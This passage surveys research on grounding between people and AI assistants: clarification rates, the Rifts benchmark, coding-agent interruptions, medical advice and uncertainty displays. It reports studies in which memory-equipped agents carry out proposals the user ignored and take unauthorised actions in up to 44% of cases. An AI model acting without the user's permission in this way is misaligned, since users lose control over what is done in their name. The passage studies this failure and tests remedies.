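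A shared way of naming things did appear, but only because people adapted to the model. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it moved pieces using identification numbers that appeared only in its instructions, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Some people began using them too, writing messages like "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers saved typing and were unambiguous, but people had to remember which piece was which or ask the model for a list. GPT-4.1 adapted little in return and kept writing full descriptions of pieces that its partner already called "the spiral" or "the checkerboard".

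The model also failed to carry corrections over from one puzzle to the next. One person asked it to add a cream piece with horizontal lines, then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. When the person made the same request in the next puzzle, the model repeated the mistake and needed the same correction. A human worker would probably have turned the piece without being asked, or at least checked whether to turn it.

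People who cannot see each other's work normally compensate by asking and confirming more, but these pairs made fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view than with it. The model's replies may have discouraged both. When a worker asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", it answered that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction instead of asking what the board looked like. The shared view made up for this because the helper could spot a misplaced piece without being told.

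### Taking what could be shared for what is shared

Partners may ask too few questions because they believe they already agree. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models can tell when two people have the same thing in mind. They used 128 recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. Each has a map that the other can't see, and the maps differ slightly. For example, the guide's map may show two parked vans while the follower's shows only the lower one. If the guide says "the parked van" and means the upper one, the follower may think of the lower one without either of them noticing.

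For 13,077 such expressions, earlier annotators had recorded separately what each person thought the words referred to. Li and colleagues gave models the conversation up to the end of the relevant stretch of the route and asked whether the two interpretations matched. The interpretations matched in 72.1% of cases. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they studied most closely, answered correctly.

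| What the model received | Interpretations matched | Not yet settled | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| The conversation and both maps | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| The conversation and the follower's map | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |

When given the maps, the model became better at recognising agreement and worse at recognising its absence. Written descriptions of the landmarks had much the same effect as pictures, while blank images made the model answer "no" most of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people had established it as common ground. The maps didn't justify that inference, since neither person could see the other's map.

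With both maps, the model answered "yes" in 72.7% of cases, almost exactly the true proportion, but many of its "yes" answers were wrong, and it was very confident in them. Of the four other models Li and colleagues tried, two shifted in the same direction, Qwen3-VL-4B shifted the other way, and Gemma 3 12B mostly answered "no" with or without maps. All five models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

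The last row of the table is closest to the position of an agent at work, which has access to its own files but not to what its user has in mind. Misunderstandings made up only 239 of the 13,077 cases, but the model missed about three in four of them when given just the follower's map. Some of its difficulty came from having to judge as an overhearer, with no way to ask "Which van?" as the follower could have.

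## What happens when common ground is presumed in real use

A chatbot that is unsure which van its user means can ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines how often chatbots do this in logs of real English conversations. The logs come from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and Bing Chat, a service with millions of users. For comparison, the study also uses MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn by its role in establishing common ground, and its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

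| Share of turns | Assistant is a chatbot | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant says much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, but this figure compares chatbots (2%) with their own users (6%). The human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate alone doesn't show that chatbots ask too little. Better evidence is that users had to correct chatbots about six times as often as they corrected human assistants, yet the chatbots asked for clarification no more often. Even this comparison is rough, because people bring different tasks to a chatbot than crowd workers bring to a staged dialogue.

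The gap in follow-up requests, which build on something the partners already understand, is harder to dismiss. Users made about 16 times as many of these requests as chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did.

Chatbots often wrote long answers that covered more than the request instead of asking for clarification. This can work well when the user only wants information, since she can skip the parts she doesn't need. But it doesn't work for an agent that has to act, because an agent that doesn't know whether "clean up the folder" means tidying or deleting can't do both.

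One misunderstanding also tended to follow another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the previous turn had also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Early misunderstandings therefore help predict later ones, but may not cause them, since a difficult request could produce both. Some users abandoned the conversation and started a new one. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

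### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, Rifts, to test whether models ask when they should:

1. They trained a small model to read a user's message and forecast what the user would do after the reply. The user might build on the reply, correct it, try to clear something up, or do none of these.
2. They applied it to opening messages from WildChat and kept those it had forecast correctly and most confidently, which gave 1,740 tasks.
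3. They gave the messages to other models. A model passes if it makes a follow-up request where the user would have built on the reply, asks for clarification where the user would have had to correct it or clear something up, and otherwise just answers.

The models averaged 23%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%. They scored 96% on messages that needed no question and 2% on the rest. About a quarter of the tasks needed no question, so a model that never asked anything would score about 25%. The models scored close to that, including o3-mini, which was trained to reason.

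Whether a task needs clarification is sometimes less clear than the scoring implies. Nobody could help much with "I need to remove a heart" without knowing more, but "What causes tailbone pain?" also counts as needing clarification, and many users would be happy with a general answer. The forecasts were only modestly better than chance across all messages, although the researchers kept the ones that turned out right. A low score on Rifts is good evidence that a model rarely asks for clarification, but weaker evidence that it should have asked in each case.

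The models could ask questions when instructed to. When the forecaster decided which messages needed a question and added an instruction to ask one, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored 54%. A similar forecaster had selected the tasks, which probably raised the score. Still, the result suggests these models had more trouble deciding when to ask a question than writing one.

### Newer models and coding agents

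The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested later ones by replaying turns from their earlier puzzle experiment, in which a person tells a model which piece to place. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions. The rate rose to 16.7% for GPT-5, then fell to 6.2% for GPT-5.5.

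GPT-5 was also about twice as likely to ask a question on turns where the model in the original experiment had placed the wrong piece (22.3%) as on turns where that model had placed the right one (11.1%). When the researchers replaced the pictures of the pieces with written descriptions, GPT-5 asked more often overall, but no longer significantly more often on the turns that had gone wrong than on the others.

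Coding agents seem to ask more as their work gets harder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Not every stop reflected doubt about what the user meant. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval before acting (11%).

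The most common reason people interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct it. In these cases the agent went ahead without something it needed, though some of that may have been information neither partner could have known to mention earlier. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, who more often approved each action in advance.

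Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. The company's data come from its own product, and Claude classified them. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The figures show that an agent can ask more questions on harder tasks, but not whether those questions prevent mistakes.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be tiresome to work with, and most requests don't need clarification. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) presents a simple version of the trade-off between asking and guessing. A customer in a shop full of jackets asks, "What size is that jacket?" The assistant can name a jacket or first ask about one of its features, such as its brand or position. It earns 1 point for naming the right jacket, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1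 for each question it asks.

If p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, guessing scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Asking a question that settles the matter scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The assistant should therefore ask whenever 2p − 1 < 0.9, that is, when p is below 0.95. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, so asking is better.

The threshold depends on the stakes, as it did when Ken was deciding whether to go to the Tate. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, guessing would be worth p − 9(1 − p), and the assistant should ask if p was below 0.99. It should ask only if the answer could narrow the choice. In about two thirds of the shopping conversations that Khebour and Krishnaswamy used for training, the reference was already clear, so an assistant that always began with a question would usually have asked unnecessarily.

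In their method, one model drafts both a question and an answer, and a second component, trained on the points, chooses between them. They report that it asked the right number of questions more consistently than two standard training methods did. The customer in these trials was a program that always answered truthfully, and the assistant had a complete list of the jackets the customer might mean. An agent in real use seldom has such a list, and it needs a good estimate of p to use the rule.

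### Proposals that the user ignored

An agent can also avoid asking a question by relying on something its user agreed to earlier. Many personal agents now keep a memory of past conversations for this purpose. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without consulting its user. It should decline the next one if she said yes, but ask her first if she moved on without answering.

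Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents can tell these cases apart. They wrote 160 scenarios, each built around an arrangement that the assistant might propose, and made five versions of each, for a total of 800 test cases:

- The user accepts the proposal.
- The user ignores it.
- The assistant never makes it.
- The user and the assistant later revise it.
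- The user accepts it only for certain situations.

The conversations cover 18 sessions over several months, and the event that finally tests the agent is the same in every version. The main measure, sensitivity, compares the versions in which the user accepted the proposal with those in which she ignored it:

sensitivity = (pairs in which the agent acts after acceptance and asks after being ignored) / (all pairs)

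An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0. One that tossed a coin each time would average 0.25.

No combination of model and memory system did better than the coin. The highest score was 0.23, which two memory systems reached, each with a different model. The memory system MemOS scored 0.75 on a standard test of keeping up with changes in what a user says, but only 0.11 on sensitivity with the same model. A system does well on the standard test by knowing the latest value of something, such as the user's current address. Two conversations can contain the same proposal and still call for different actions, so remembering the proposal correctly doesn't help.

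Giving a model more of the conversation may do harm. With the full conversation history available, the four models were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out a proposal the user had ignored than to take the same action when nobody had proposed it. In another test, when one model received the text of the assistant's proposals on top of what its memory system had stored, the share of ignored proposals it carried out rose from 26% to 53%.

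Part of the problem is that memory systems extract facts, preferences and events from conversations but usually drop who suggested something and how the other person responded. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases. When the sales pitch arrives weeks later, such an agent finds what looks like an instruction from her.

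Storage can't be the whole explanation, though. When the models had the complete conversation, 71% of their errors occurred even though the evidence they needed was available.

### Why acceptance matters for an agent that acts

In ordinary conversation, people can usually correct a mistaken belief about common ground in the next turn, as Bob did when he told Alice that his baby was ten months old. But if an agent sends an email based on such a belief, the user may not find out until she reads the reply. When an agent acts for a user, common ground determines what the agent is allowed to do as well as what the two can leave unsaid.

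A good model of the user's tastes doesn't solve this. She may dislike sales pitches and still want to see who sent them. The agent could learn of her dislike by observation, but she has to give it permission to refuse pitches in her name, and she can limit or withdraw that permission. If speakers are accountable for what they say, her permission also affects whether she is accountable for the refusal.

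Permission isn't always explicit. Clark and Brennan count a relevant next turn as good evidence of understanding, but someone can understand a proposal without agreeing to it. In WildChat conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24.3% of the assistants' proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, for example by going along with them. The agents they tested responded to implicit acceptance much like they did to being ignored. Their main test covers the clearest cases by contrasting an explicit yes with no response. An agent that insisted on an explicit yes would do well on this test but might annoy users who thought they had already agreed.

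### Recording what the user accepted

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which proposals the user accepted. Adding this information to a list of the proposals raised sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.34 for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 0.07 to 0.41 for DeepSeek-Flash, but sensitivity stayed near zero for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In a separate comparison, even with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-Flash scored only 0.16 when it had to infer from the conversations what the user had accepted, compared with 0.73 when it was given this information.

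That experiment supplied the correct answers, which a real agent would have to find for itself. Chen and colleagues therefore built an addition to existing agents that has three parts:

1. A ledger lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and the words that show this.
2. A gate compares any consequential action with the ledger before the agent takes it.
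3. A further check goes back to the original conversation in case the ledger has missed a proposal or a revision.

With the full conversation history, this raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49. With a memory system called LangMem, DeepSeek's sensitivity rose less, from 0.17 to 0.36, and Qwen's rose from 0.21 to 0.51. Unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% and from 44% to 8%. Greater caution alone could not have produced these results, because an agent that asks after every proposal gets no credit for sensitivity.

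The ledger's own contribution is less certain. The researchers also tested a version that applied the same rules and consulted the original conversation but kept no ledger. With MemOS, adding the ledger raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.44 but made no significant difference for Qwen. Much of the benefit may come from checking before acting.

Even with the ledger, the agents got about half or more of the pairs wrong. When the user had accepted a proposal only for certain situations, each unaided agent acted in those situations and asked in others in at most 43% of pairs. Every action took place in a simulation, and all four models are small, inexpensive versions, so stronger ones may do better.

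### Medical advice from a model that knows the answer

A record of what the user has accepted can't help with something she never mentioned. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this kind of failure. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

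Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The knowledge was evidently in the models, so much of it must have been lost in the conversation. Users often left out symptoms that mattered and did not always take up a model's correct suggestions. In one pair of conversations, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

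A doctor would not expect a patient to know which symptoms matter and would ask about them. The experiment does not show how many errors would have been avoided with better questions, since some arose after the model had given good advice, and the models are from 2024. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that people who consult a model will make good decisions just because it scores well on medical questions.

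### What clarifying questions do to the user

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that an assistant's questions can make users less careful, even though asking more of them seems the obvious way to avoid presuming common ground. They asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the others first answered two questions about their preferences.

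One scenario involved buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether participants wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so that those who answered questions received advice matching their answers. Each participant dealt with three scenarios, and in two of them the recommendation broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that participants could install themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

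| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

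All these differences were statistically significant. The questions also made participants more satisfied, though not more trusting of the assistant in general.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. People who had stated their preferences got recommendations that fitted them better, so requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases. The better fit could also have raised acceptance of faulty recommendations, since participants who had answered no questions sometimes rejected one because they disliked it, without noticing the fault. Participants who had answered questions pointed out the planted fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

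The results are more worrying among people who answered the assistant's questions. They accepted a faulty paragraph 72% of the time when the assistant had asked about its topic and 59% of the time when it had not. They pointed out the fault 23% of the time when the assistant had asked about the topic and 37% when it had not. Topics and faults were balanced across participants, so the difference did not arise simply because one group of faults was harder to spot. Discussing one detail of a topic, such as who will install the lock, seems to make people less likely to check other details, such as when it will arrive.

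Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat such a topic as settled. Grounding would normally justify this, because partners don't need to repeat what they have already established. But people are mistaken when they assume that discussing the preference also settled the deadline, which they never discussed.

The study doesn't establish that feeling understood made people check less. Participants who answered questions felt better understood and also checked less, but the researchers did not vary the feeling separately. They point out that people may read advice tailored to their choices more quickly, regardless of how understood they feel. Having already thought about the options could also make the advice faster to read. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the questions and then ignore the answers, or tailor the advice using preferences collected in some other way.

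ELIZA's users felt understood even though the program didn't understand them. Here the assistant did use what people told it, so feeling understood was more reasonable, but that feeling is still no better a sign that the rest of the advice is correct. The participants were also making imaginary decisions, and people may read more carefully when they are going to pay for the lock.

### Showing the user what the model is unsure of

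A model could also tell its partner when it is unsure, so she knows which parts to check. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recorded moves from sessions of their puzzle task in which the helper could not see the model's board or the 24 pieces it chose from. The model had chosen correctly in only about 36% of these moves.

The researchers showed these moves to 210 people in the UK, who took the helper's point of view. For each move, participants said how likely it was to be right and whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the model to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Everyone saw the same moves, but each of the five groups received different information about them.

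| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed only about wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

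People who saw only the original messages could not tell the model's right moves from its wrong ones. The model often just repeated the helper's vague description, so "I've placed the pink piece" sounded equally plausible whichever pink piece it had chosen. Well-placed expressions of doubt helped people about as much as seeing the board did.

But the researchers had used the right answers to place those expressions of doubt, marking about half the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. This shows that people can make good use of a reliable warning, but a working model would have to produce the warning without access to the right answers.

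For the more realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They then calculated the entropy of its answer, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to piece i. H is 0 when one piece has all the probability and ln 24 ≈ 3.18 when all 24 are equally likely. The message expressed doubt whenever H was above 1.34, which is about its value when the probability is split evenly among four pieces.

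These warnings were little better than marking moves at random. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves. Participants accepted 49% of the correct moves that carried a mistaken warning, compared with 87% of the same moves without it. Overall, people who saw these warnings distinguished right from wrong moves no better than people who saw only the descriptions, and possibly worse.

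As instructions became vaguer, the model's uncertainty rose along with its errors. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while its uncertainty hardly changed. Often the model switched to a wrong piece and was almost as confident in it, instead of dividing its confidence among the lookalikes. It is hard for an agent to report this kind of misunderstanding because it has no sign that anything is wrong. For the same reason, the rule for when to ask about a jacket is of little use if the model's value for p is too high.

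A model can describe a move precisely without detecting its own uncertainty. Precise descriptions cut people's acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% without making them reject more correct ones, because they could compare the description with the piece they had in mind. The researchers ensured the descriptions were accurate, but a model that misperceived a piece might also describe it wrongly. Participants also couldn't reply to the model, so the study measured what they said they would do. Still, describing an action precisely is easier than judging when to express doubt. If an agent says "I'll delete the 14 oldest files" instead of "I'll clean up the folder", the user can object before it acts, even if the agent hasn't inferred that she wanted the files tidied rather than deleted.
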